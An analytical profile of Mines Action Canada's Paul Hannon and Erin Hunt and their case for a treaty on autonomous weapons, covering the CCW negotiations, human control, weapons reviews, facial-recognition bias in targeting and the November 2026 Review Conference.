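# Paul Hannon and Erin Hunt of Mines Action Canada on autonomous weapons

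## Paul Hannon, Erin Hunt and the campaign they helped to found

Paul Hannon and Erin Hunt are Canadian disarmament campaigners who have successively led Mines Action Canada, a small non-governmental organisation that works against landmines and other weapons that harm civilians indiscriminately. Since 2013 both have argued that governments should ban autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them "killer robots". Hannon and Hunt came to the subject from landmine campaigning and aid work, and Hannon in particular thinks about autonomous weapons by comparing them with landmines.

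### A landmine group

Mines Action Canada began in late 1994 as a coalition of Canadian organisations opposed to anti-personnel mines. It wanted a total ban, more Canadian money for clearing mines abroad, and an immediate halt to Canada's production and exports. Science for Peace's *The Mines Action Coalition* (1996), a sympathetic account, mentions a steering committee, one part-time coordinator and information packages mailed to every member of Parliament. When the foreign minister, André Ouellet, publicly supported destroying Canada's stockpile, Science for Peace gave the coalition "some credit". On 17 January 1996 the government announced a moratorium on producing, exporting and using these mines.

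The coalition was the Canadian partner of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which grew out of an effort six organisations started in 1992. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, the next foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, opened a treaty process in October 1996, and 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. The international campaign shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. In 2003 Mines Action Canada helped to found a sister body, the Cluster Munition Coalition. Cluster munitions open in mid-air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, some of which fail to explode and lie in the ground like mines. A convention against them followed in 2008.

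People in this field call their approach humanitarian disarmament, which means seeking to ban or restrict a weapon because of what it does to people, whatever its place in the military balance. Mines Action Canada now also applies this approach to explosive weapons in towns, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. It does this work with very few people; its *Our team* lists three, including Hunt.

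### Two careers

Hannon spent fifteen years in Canadian development work, with Oxfam Canada and the International Development Research Centre among others, before he became executive director of Mines Action Canada in July 1998. Governments had signed the landmine treaty seven months earlier, so his experience as director was in the work that follows a ban, such as clearing mines, helping survivors and checking that states comply. He sat on the committee that oversees *Landmine Monitor*, the yearly report on compliance, and in 2011, according to his biography on the Mines Action Canada site, he led the merger of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. He was also treasurer of the killer robots campaign and sat on its steering committee.

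Hunt started at Mines Action Canada as a youth volunteer in 2003, in a training program that Hannon had built. She has worked in humanitarian disarmament since 2006. According to her biography on the Mines Action Canada site, she also worked with landmine survivors in Uganda and spent two years at *Landmine Monitor* and its cluster munition counterpart, researching casualties and the help that victims receive. By 2014 she was the organisation's program officer, and she later became its program manager. Gender and disarmament became one of her specialities.

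In 2017 Hunt took part in the negotiations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons for civil society, on the team of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the coalition that won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. According to her profile at Interview Her, a directory of women experts, she worked on Articles 6 and 7, which oblige states to help victims, clean up contaminated land and assist one another in doing so. The treaty came into force in January 2021 without Canada's signature. The negotiations gave Hunt direct experience of a disarmament treaty that its supporters completed without the states that own the weapon.

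In January 2023 Mines Action Canada (2023) announced that Hunt would serve as co-director alongside Hannon until he retired in July, and would then become executive director. She had the title by 7 July, when Mines Action Canada (2023) called her executive director in a press release on American cluster munitions for Ukraine and quoted Hannon only as vice chair of the international landmine and cluster munition campaign.

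### The founding of the campaign

Representatives of seven organisations agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, and they launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). Some sources therefore date the campaign to 2012 and others to 2013. Mines Action Canada has used both years, 2012 in Hannon's biography and 2013 in its *Biennial Report* (2025).

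The seven organisations were Human Rights Watch, the British weapons-law group Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences and Mines Action Canada. Two more joined the steering committee before the launch. A month after the New York meeting, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the first long report on autonomous weapons by a non-governmental organisation. Two days later, the United States issued the first national policy on autonomy in weapons. The campaign's own *Our first year of campaigning* put its membership at 48 organisations in 23 countries by late 2013. At the end of 2025 the campaign had 301 member organisations in 76 countries.

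Mines Action Canada was one of the campaign's seven founders, and Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021, so the campaign's positions were not necessarily Hannon's or Hunt's ideas. Their organisation did do a good deal of the routine work, though. The campaign's outreach manager worked from its Ottawa office, and for several years Mines Action Canada managed the campaign's money and staff. That arrangement ended in 2025, when the campaign began to operate as an independent Swiss association, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

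### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, counts because once the crew has switched it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving the individual shots. A remotely controlled Reaper drone does not, because a crew on the ground watches the video and decides whether to fire. Mines Action Canada made the same distinction in its early press releases, which it has gathered on its media page. It wrote that armed drones still have a pilot who makes the decisions, and that an autonomous weapon would remove that person.

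The early texts draw an awkward line between existing and future weapons. In 2013 and 2014 the campaigners wrote that "fully autonomous weapons" did not yet exist, although guns like the Phalanx had been at sea for decades. They acknowledged that several armies already used systems with "various degrees of autonomy", so only the word "fully" distinguished weapons in service from those of the future, and states have never agreed on what it means. Some technical writers would draw the boundary elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications (2025)* singles out systems that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, on the ground that modern AI brings its own risks, such as poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings. An older automatic gun would probably fall outside that narrower class.

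The campaign wants meaningful human control in place of autonomy, so that a person understands, decides on and answers for each use of force. An officer has meaningful control if they have studied a target, know what the weapon will do when it arrives and can call it off. Someone who approves a list of names every few seconds because a computer produced it may not have that control, even though a human is formally "in the loop". Software that produces such lists is called a targeting decision-support system. It is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above, because a person approves what it proposes, but Stop Killer Robots widened its mandate in 2025 to include it.

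International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Two of its duties matter most here. Attackers must distinguish between fighters and civilians, and they must not launch an attack when they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. States that have joined the relevant treaty must also review new weapons before using them. States disagree about whether these existing rules are enough.

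### How the Geneva talks work

States have mostly argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Members can add protocols to this UN treaty, each dealing with one kind of weapon. Campaigners' favorite precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army had fielded it. The member states meet once a year and decide what to discuss. Since 2017 they have assigned autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts, in which diplomats, military officers and government lawyers work on possible rules and report back. The group cannot adopt a treaty, and only the member states can open negotiations on a new protocol.

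The members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. On 15 November 2013, when they first took up autonomous weapons, a single objection would have stopped them. No state objected, and the members agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014. The campaigners in the room applauded. In January 2017, one of the campaign's founders described the process as "aiming low and going slow" in Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017).

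States that are building these weapons have little reason to walk out of a forum that works by consensus, because nobody can outvote them there. But consensus also prevents a majority from acting on its own. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states, three of them only observers, which said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the "rolling text", the draft elements that the group's chair keeps revising. Four more states joined them in November. In a forum that votes, these states could at least test support for their proposal. The UN General Assembly does vote, and 164 countries there supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would.

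### The public record

Hannon and Hunt have made their case in blog posts, statements at the UN, newspaper and magazine articles, and comments to the press. Hunt has signed more of this work. ExpertFile, a directory of speakers, lists her statements at the CCW in April 2015 and April 2016, the second on the legal review of new weapons, and a statement for the whole campaign at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2016. She wrote about killer robots and feminist foreign policy in 2019, and about AI and the bombing of Gaza in 2024. Hannon is more often quoted. In April 2014, Global News' *Stop killer war machines* reported his view that such weapons signal a profound change in the nature of warfare.

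Hunt's byline on Mines Action Canada's *What's New* page shows that she posted a text, not necessarily that she wrote it. The launch press release of April 2013 appears under her name, but it is a joint text of the campaign and quotes Hannon, not Hunt, from Mines Action Canada. Other pages she posted may contain his speeches. From the summer of 2013 the organisation signed most posts in its own name, and UN statements give the position of an organisation or coalition even when one person reads them out. Three signed posts from the spring of 2013 are therefore the safest guide to what Hannon and Hunt each thought at the beginning.

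On the day of the London launch, Hannon published "Learning from the past, protecting the future", a post for Mines Action Canada that compared autonomous weapons with landmines and cluster munitions. Governments had waited for a global crisis before acting on landmines, and fifteen years of clearance had still not ended it. They acted sooner on cluster munitions, before use had spread as widely, and they could act on autonomous weapons before anyone had used them. Hannon pointed out that mines and bomblets had been advanced weapons in their day, and that the trouble began once people had planted or fired them, because from then on no human controlled who would die or when. He also worried that the technology would fail, just as aircraft crash, computers freeze and satellite navigation sends people to the wrong place, and that the weapons would spread, since "desperate dictators" had managed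 to acquire other sophisticated arms.

The comparison with mines was already circulating among the founders. Three members of Article 36 had made it in March 2012, in a statement that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints in its casebook on the law of war. The comparison is stronger on human control than on telling civilians from soldiers. With both weapons, no person decides at the moment of harm, however good the sensors become. But while a mine cannot tell a child from a soldier, a weapon with cameras and software might do so some of the time, and testing would have to show how often.

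Hunt's post for Mines Action Canada, "Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics", of 15 May 2013, also addresses the worry about failure. Journalists covering the launch kept citing Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose robots must not harm humans, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Hunt observed that his stories are mostly about sensible rules producing strange and dangerous behaviour that the programmers had not foreseen. She concluded that a set of parameters would not be enough to govern an autonomous weapon and that only a pre-emptive ban would do. Fiction can illustrate this, but it is not evidence for it. The argument also has a gap, because Asimov's laws are instructions inside a machine, and we can infer little from their failure about laws that bind commanders, such as limits on where and for how long they may leave a weapon switched on.

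She had come closer to that kind of law nine days earlier in "Avoiding Rabbit Holes Through Policy and Law", a post for Mines Action Canada that compares the two national positions then in writing. Relying on Human Rights Watch's analysis, Hunt described the American directive of 2012 as a moratorium of up to ten years on lethal fully autonomous weapons, weakened by waivers. "Moratorium" is too strong a word for a rule that senior officials could waive. The British position, which she took from Article 36, was a patchwork of statements. Britain promised human control without defining it, left future development open, and held that existing law was sufficient. Hunt looked for a Canadian policy and found none. She advised Canada to copy the American restriction on lethal force without the time limit or the waivers.

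The post's most useful passage is about the British promise. Hunt supposed that most people would take human control to mean that a human makes the final decision to fire, but she wanted governments to say exactly what they meant by it. She did not define it herself, and expected that settling on a definition would take "a very large discussion" with governments, soldiers, roboticists and everyone else.

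## The case for banning autonomous weapons by treaty

In 2013 Hunt was asking governments what they meant by human control, and within three years she and Hannon were telling governments at the UN what they should agree to. They make most of their case in four statements to the members of the CCW. Hannon gave the earliest at the meeting of experts in April 2016, and Mines Action Canada published it the same day. Mines Action Canada made another that December at the Fifth Review Conference, the five-yearly meeting where members review the whole treaty.

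Hannon later addressed the Group of Governmental Experts online from Ottawa. Mines Action Canada posted that speech without a date, but he probably gave it at the group's September 2020 session, since he quoted the instructions that Canada's foreign minister received in December 2019 and thanked the organisers for allowing remote participation. Hunt delivered the most recent statement, "Way Forward", in Geneva in early September 2025, and Mines Action Canada's post of the text is dated 10 September.

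Across their statements, Hannon and Hunt argue that no machine should decide to kill a person, and that combat is too unpredictable to trust a machine with that decision. They say the legal reviews that states already run on new weapons cannot settle whether it is moral to let a machine kill, and are not required to cover police use. They add that a ban would not hinder civilian research, because no civilian needs a machine that decides to kill. They therefore want states to agree on a treaty before the weapons spread.

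### Whether a machine may decide to kill

In April 2016 Hannon asked the delegates whether they wanted to live in a world where algorithms can decide to take a life. He called this the fundamental question, and he wanted the same answer for policing, border control and crowd control as for war. On this view, handing the decision to a machine is wrong even if the machine never makes a mistake. Hannon offered little argument for it beyond saying that war is a human activity and that removing people from it is dangerous for everybody. Philosophers who agree with him usually add that a person about to be killed is owed someone's judgement that the killing is justified, and that software sorting sensor data makes no such judgement.

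Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that machines could spare civilians. One of them is Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Halifax. In 2018, Mines Action Canada announced a public debate between him and Noel Sharkey, one of the campaign's co-founders. According to the defenders' argument, a frightened or exhausted soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway, while a machine has no life to protect and could wait until the figure raised a weapon. If that held in practice, some civilians would die because of a ban, and its supporters would have to say how many such deaths they would accept to keep a person in charge. Neither Hannon nor Hunt addressed that question in the four statements.

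Their organisation disputed the prediction instead. In December 2016 Mines Action Canada complained that some delegates underestimated the training, experience, humanity and situational awareness that soldiers bring to a decision. It did not believe that an algorithm could replicate these, and wanted robotics used only to inform human decisions. Its view of what algorithms could do is a forecast, now ten years old, and the only evidence it gave was its conversations with engineers.

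In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often promise more precision and less killing, but today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have instead brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust a manufacturer's promises, but it is a poor test of MacIntosh's side of the argument because the devastation may have resulted more from what commanders chose to attack than from how their weapons found it. A better test would compare an autonomous weapon with the soldiers it would replace, in the same place and under the same orders.

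### Unpredictable combat

Hannon also raised a concern about reliability that does not depend on the moral objection. Factory robots work well because nothing unexpected happens around them. Driverless cars need much more testing, partly because their surroundings are less predictable. Combat is the least predictable setting of all, so robotic weapons would be much more prone to failure, and commanders need weapons they can rely on.

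Driverless taxis have since gone into service in several cities, after the long testing that Hannon expected. Nobody on an ordinary street is trying to fool the car, but an enemy will disguise vehicles, jam signals and study the software's mistakes. No peacetime trial can include a trick that nobody has thought of yet. The ICRC adds that modern AI makes this problem worse when it is non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. The person who switches on such a weapon may not know whom or what it will strike, or when.

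The argument from unpredictability is weaker in simple settings. When a Phalanx gun fires at missiles over open sea, there are few civilians and few unexpected events. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to limit where, for how long and against what a commander may use an autonomous weapon, but only sometimes a reason to forbid it. The ICRC, which says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons, takes roughly this position. It would prohibit those that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale.

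### What weapons reviews leave out

Governments that consider existing law sufficient often point to Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a member state that develops or buys a new weapon to check whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and no outside body checks its work. A reviewer assessing an autonomous drone would study the test data, ask whether the drone can tell soldiers from civilians where the army plans to fly it, and perhaps approve it for open desert but not for a town.

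Mines Action Canada wanted states to make their Article 36 weapons reviews more rigorous and more open, but separately, so that this would not take time from work on a treaty. It pointed out that Article 36 does not oblige states to review weapons for use outside armed conflict, such as by police or border guards. It also argued that no review can establish whether the "public conscience" accepts a machine that kills without meaningful human control.

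That phrase echoes the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. Where no specific rule exists, the clause leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Some lawyers think a reviewer must take the clause into account, which would bring moral questions at least partly within a review. Still, a lawyer in a defence ministry is badly placed to decide what the public conscience requires, and lawyers in different ministries would decide differently. The organisation's better point is that reviewers apply rules rather than make them, so if no rule requires human control, a reviewer has no ground for rejecting a weapon that lacks it. The organisation therefore demands that new law come first and that reviews be based on it.

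The organisation is right about policing, but its point is also an argument against the CCW, the forum where it was speaking. The CCW applies to armed conflict, so its members would have to state expressly that a new protocol also covers the police. The landmine treaty avoids this gap because its members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances".

### The cost to civilian research

Hannon accepted that states did not want to hamper useful research, but argued that a ban would not do so because the "kill decision" has no civilian equivalent. He had heard this the week before from a senior executive of a robotics company, at a workshop on autonomous weapons. In December 2016 Mines Action Canada attributed the same claim to "a Canadian robotics expert", probably the same person. Hannon listed technologies that would improve remotely controlled weapons and also have peaceful uses,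 such as sensors, encryption and virtual reality, which might help rescuers search a ruin or let a parent watch a school play from far away.

The claim is true in the narrow sense that civilian machines such as tractors don't need to decide whom to kill, but that decision is a small part of an autonomous weapon. A delivery drone has to find its way, recognise a person in a garden and keep track of them as it descends. A weapon needs the same abilities, and any bias in how the software recognises people carries over to it. To arm the drone, an engineer adds an explosive and a rule for when to set it off. Researchers could keep working on navigation and recognition under a ban, as Hannon said, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it because civilian drones and weapons share so much technology. A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may differ by one software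 setting. Landmines are easier to verify because inspectors can count them and watch soldiers destroy them. Hannon and Hunt did not discuss verification in any of the four statements.

Hannon also went further than his informant in saying that a ban would have no impact on funding for AI or robotics. Armies pay for a good deal of robotics research, and some of that money would presumably disappear if they could no longer buy the result. Hannon himself welcomed one effect on funding in the same speech, when he said that a ban would let governments, companies and universities direct investment towards technologies with the most benefit outside the military.

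### Three earlier bans

Hannon used history to answer the objection that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. He told the delegates in April 2016 that three new treaties banning weapons had come into force in the previous twenty years, and that states had wanted each ban even though the general rules of war already covered the weapon. He did not name the three, but he must have meant the blinding-laser protocol, the landmine treaty and the convention on cluster munitions. He could have added the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997.

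This shows that a specific ban is not always redundant where general rules apply. But two of the three treaties are poor models for banning a weapon before it is used, because armies had laid mines and dropped cluster munitions for decades before governments acted. Only the blinding-laser protocol came before use, and states gave up little when they adopted it, since they kept the lasers they valued most, for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Armies want autonomy for many tasks, including flying drones where the enemy jams the radio link, so they would give up far more under a ban on autonomous weapons.

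The laser protocol supports Hannon's case better on the question of definitions. By the time of his online speech, delegates had spent years discussing what an autonomous weapon is. He reminded them that the protocol defines permanent blindness but not a laser weapon. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and negotiators agreed to it without defining the weapon further. This is a fair answer to delaying tactics. But the drafters could leave the weapon undefined because they could describe the injury. An autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one, and the only difference is whether and how a person decided to kill. A treaty on autonomous weapons therefore has to describe that decision, and states have yet to agree on what makes human control meaningful.

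The landmine precedent has weakened somewhat. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty, and they have since left. Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations. Canada told the other members that the obligations bind "at all times", and in a separate paper Canada (2025) warned that the withdrawals "undermine decades of progress" and could make mines seem normal again. In a statement on Mines Action Canada letterhead, young campaigners called the withdrawals a "dangerous and unprecedented setback".

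These replies condemn the withdrawals but don't address whether a ban on a useful weapon will hold when its members most want that weapon. The five governments accepted the mine ban while an invasion seemed unlikely, and left it when they thought mines might help to stop one. A government in that position would be at least as reluctant to give up autonomous drones. The campaigners can fairly point out that the great majority of members have stayed in the treaty, but the withdrawals still make it harder to promise that such a ban will hold.

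### From a ban to duties of control

In April 2016 Hannon asked for a "pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons systems" and for an expert group with a mandate to negotiate it. That December Mines Action Canada settled for asking for the group, which the members agreed to create. By the time of his online speech, Hannon had a more detailed treaty in mind, with three elements:

- a general duty on states to keep the use of force under meaningful human control;
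- a ban on those autonomous weapons that are morally or legally unacceptable in themselves;
- specific duties that help to keep people in control of all other autonomous weapons.

This is a smaller demand than a ban on the whole class. A navy could keep its Phalanx guns if the crew controlled when and where they operated. The demand is also easier to defend, because it no longer depends on the uncertain line between "fully" autonomous weapons and the automatic guns already at sea. Hannon still used the phrase "pre-emptive ban", and closed by asking whether future diplomats would have to write a treaty for victims because this generation had missed the chance of one. Hunt did not use the phrase in 2025. According to Mines Action Canada, she endorsed the call by 42 states for negotiations on "a new instrument", left it to states whether to hold them in the CCW or another body, and devoted much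 of her time to the views of engineering students.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) found a serious gap in the draft that the expert group's chair had been revising. The delegates had not dealt with autonomous weapons that target people, which the campaign wants to prohibit. The campaign also worried that the delegates were neglecting human control because they were talking so much about compliance with existing law. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, called for a specific prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Hannon's moral objection applies most directly to these weapons, so a treaty without that prohibition would leave out the main thing he asked for in April 2016.

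### Whether "pre-emptive" still fits

In a blog post that accompanied a talk in Halifax early in 2018, Hannon called autonomous weapons the "third revolution in warfare", usually counted after gunpowder and nuclear arms. He argued for acting quickly, writing that states could stop this revolution before it started and "before anyone is injured or killed".

By 2026 that description may no longer have been accurate. The ICRC called autonomous weapons "already a reality" in June, and Stop Killer Robots wrote in August that armies were deploying them on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. Yet according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use by late August. Their leaders warned in a joint statement that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines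 that target human beings autonomously. In November activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few instances but not widely, according to its report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The ICRC's definition is broad enough to include guns like the Phalanx, which are not new. The red line concerns attacks on people, and it is harder to confirm that those were autonomous, because an investigator who finds a drone's wreckage cannot easily tell whether an operator approved the last few seconds of its flight. A ban on all autonomous weapons would therefore not be "pre-emptive", but a ban on those that target people may still be, though the campaign believes it is already too late for that in some places.

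"Preventive" is the more accurate word. The ICRC uses it, and describes the laser protocol as a success because states acted before the weapons were widely used. The argument for acting quickly still holds, since armies are less willing to give up a weapon once they have bought large numbers of it and trained with it. But the campaigners can no longer say, as Hannon did in 2018, that states can act before anyone gets hurt.

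### The Review Conference of November 2026

The campaigners had hoped that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in the third week of November 2026, would open negotiations. Support had grown quickly since Hunt spoke. According to the *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the number of states ready to negotiate on the chair's draft had risen from 42 to more than 70 by March. On 4 September the expert group adopted by consensus a final report that included a set of elements for an instrument. According to a United Nations transcript, the group left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

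Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Its August count of 130 states must include some outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia opposed binding negotiations. Either country could have blocked them alone under the consensus rule.

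In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how they chose that verb. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his reading of motives needs some caution. By his account, the draft at about two in the morning still committed members to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected both to negotiating and to that phrase, and by half past three both were gone. The remaining mandate is to elaborate "an instrument" by consensus. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, and any member can block a binding one later.

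Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, said the coming work would determine which weapons states could ban and which they should regulate, so the structure Hannon had proposed is still under consideration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less positively. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the members had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

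Hunt does not appear in the news reports of the conference, so her 2025 statement remains the best guide to her position. Someone using the name Paul Hannon commented under Løvold's article that pathways to a treaty still existed but "do not lead through the CCW", and that the CCW had achieved nothing of substance since 1995. It is not certain that this was the former director, and the commenter overlooked a 2003 CCW protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. The advice is consistent with Hannon's online speech, in which he called for a treaty "either here or elsewhere". Campaigners went outside the CCW for the landmine and cluster munition treaties after talks there fell short. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.

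Stop Killer Robots had also described a way within the convention to get around the veto. Under Article 8, any member can propose a protocol, and if a majority of 65 states agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all countries. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the draft, one more than necessary. But states must adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could attend the conference and claim its veto again.

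## Gender, bias and the choice of targets

Hannon and Hunt object to machines that kill, whoever the victim is. In two articles Hunt also asked who the victims would be. She gave most of her answer in OpenCanada's *Why ‘killer robots’ are neither feminist nor ethical* (2019) and added to it in early 2020 in a post for Stop Killer Robots, *Killer robots, feminism… and a feminist foreign policy?* She makes four claims:

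- AI absorbs human prejudice, both from training data that reflect a "patriarchal and racist society" and from a profession that is mostly male.
- If software misidentifies people of colour and no human has meaningful control over targeting, weapons will attack people who should not be targets.
- Men already become targets in war because of their sex, age and location, and removing human judgement would compound this.
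- Autonomous weapons could serve sexual violence, because rape in war is mostly a tactic for asserting power and shaming a population.

In *Gender in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Hunt defines gender as a society's ideas about how women, men and non-binary people should act, not as biological sex. If women collect the firewood, for example, they may be the only people who know about mines in the forest, and a survey team that talks only to men will miss the minefield. A weapon can sense a voice, a body or a pattern of phone calls but not a social role like this, and someone has to decide in advance what those signals mean.

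### A mostly male profession

Hunt cited an estimate by the magazine *Wired* and Element AI, a Montreal software company, that only 12 per cent of leading machine-learning researchers were women. She reported the figure correctly, but it covers only contributors to three big machine-learning conferences, according to *AI’s Gender Imbalance*. When Element AI reviewed 21 conferences in 2019, it found a share of 18 per cent. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge gives 22 per cent for AI professionals in general. In LinkedIn data reported by CIO Dive, women's share of AI jobs was about ten percentage points below their share of other jobs.

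None of these figures measures how the sex of programmers affects a program's errors. A mixed team that trains software on mostly white, male faces will probably get skewed software, and an all-male team can discover the skew by testing each group separately. Women on the team might make such testing more likely, but Hunt gave no evidence for that. Her claim that software makes more mistakes about some people than others is better supported, because laboratories have measured the difference.

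### From unequal errors to unequal risk

The best measurements of bias come from facial recognition. The software scores how alike two faces are and reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold set by its operator. A false match links a person to someone else's photograph. In 2019 NIST, the American standards institute, found that false matches could be ten or even a hundred times as frequent in some groups as in others. *Facial Recognition Bias* (CaraComp, 2026) still cites this result. Biometric Update reported that in 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found that software for the London police also performed unequally across groups, but only at low thresholds.

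The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives more detailed figures for the program that British police forces use to search their national database. The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody pictures. They ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false.

To see what such error rates would mean in a weapon, suppose an army installs this program in a drone, gives it a list of wanted people and lets the drone attack anyone the program matches to the list. A thousand civilians from each group, none of them on the list, each pass the camera once.

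| Group | False-match rate at a threshold of 0.8 | Civilians attacked per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |

A Black civilian would face well over a hundred times the risk that a white civilian would. The exact ratio is unreliable, because the rate of 0.04 per cent represents only about one false match in so few searches, but the laboratory found the gap statistically significant.

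If a person reviewed the drone's matches and rejected nine out of ten false ones in every group, the drone would kill five or six Black civilians per thousand and almost no white ones. Everyone would be safer, but the ratio would not change. Human judgement, which is Hunt's remedy, would reduce the harm, but would make it more equal only if the reviewer was good at telling apart the faces that the software confuses.

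A real list would probably be much shorter than 180,000 names, which would reduce false matches, but dust, distance and bad light would cause more errors. In many wars, nearly everyone within a weapon's range belongs to one group. With unequal error rates, a weapon that passed its trials at home would then misidentify people far more often abroad.

### What a careful setting costs

Engineers can reduce a bias once they have measured it. At a threshold of 0.9 the same program made no false matches, but it found 98 per cent of the Asian people in the database, compared with 91 per cent of the white people and 87 per cent of the Black people. Its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that the police were using an outdated version and that later ones had much less bias. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a replacement from another company, Idemia, has settings with no significant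 differences between groups. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser reports that the laboratory also tested newer software for live video and found no significant differences at two of the three thresholds it considered.

A test with only 401 volunteers can miss small differences. Singal (2026) finds in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps remain in NIST's latest results. Sanon (2026) describes research in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* showing that no single measure of fairness is reliable. Still, Hunt's description of AI that "can't identify people of colour, especially dark-skinned women" was probably closer to the truth in 2019 than it is now.

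But someone has to choose a careful setting and keep to it. In 2024 British police chiefs raised the threshold for a match on their facial recognition database to curb bias, then reversed the decision a month later. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, and that forces complained they were losing leads. An army that wants more targets would face the same pressure to lower the threshold.

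The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who sees clearly and stays calm, when fear, anger and prejudice distort real soldiers' decisions in combat. This is a fair objection to Hunt, who says little in either article about how well soldiers choose targets. Her side can answer that a software fault recurs in every copy, while one soldier's prejudice affects only the people that soldier meets. But engineers can also correct every copy at once, so a lot depends on whether armies test their weapons and act on the results.

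### When sex is the criterion

Testing and better data help only when the software is making a mistake, not when an army decides that being a man of fighting age in a certain place is enough to make someone a target. Under that rule, even software that recognised men perfectly would kill farmers and doctors along with fighters. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that biased systems may mistake women for objects and class civilian men as combatants. The first would be an error, but the second could result from either an error or a rule like this.

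Hunt gave no examples of men targeted in this way. One example is Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys in 1995 after separating them from the women. People made those decisions, so human judgement does not reliably prevent such killing. Automation would make it easier, because a machine could not refuse and a commander would need fewer willing subordinates.

The two kinds of bias can also harm different people. In the drone example, an order to attack only men would have spared all 99 Black women and none of the four Black men. A treaty would therefore need rules about what may count as a target, as well as a standard of accuracy, to address all of Hunt's concern. The ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the campaign and the ICRC both want, would rule out every profile of this kind.

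*New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (2020) presents two papers in which Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) takes these arguments further. Hunt mainly fears that weapons will carry existing prejudice into targeting. Acheson argues that killing people by racial, gendered or other categories violates their dignity, even if the weapon categorizes them correctly. Acheson also argues that gender-based violence often goes unpunished already, and that autonomous weapons would make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

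### "Robots won't rape"

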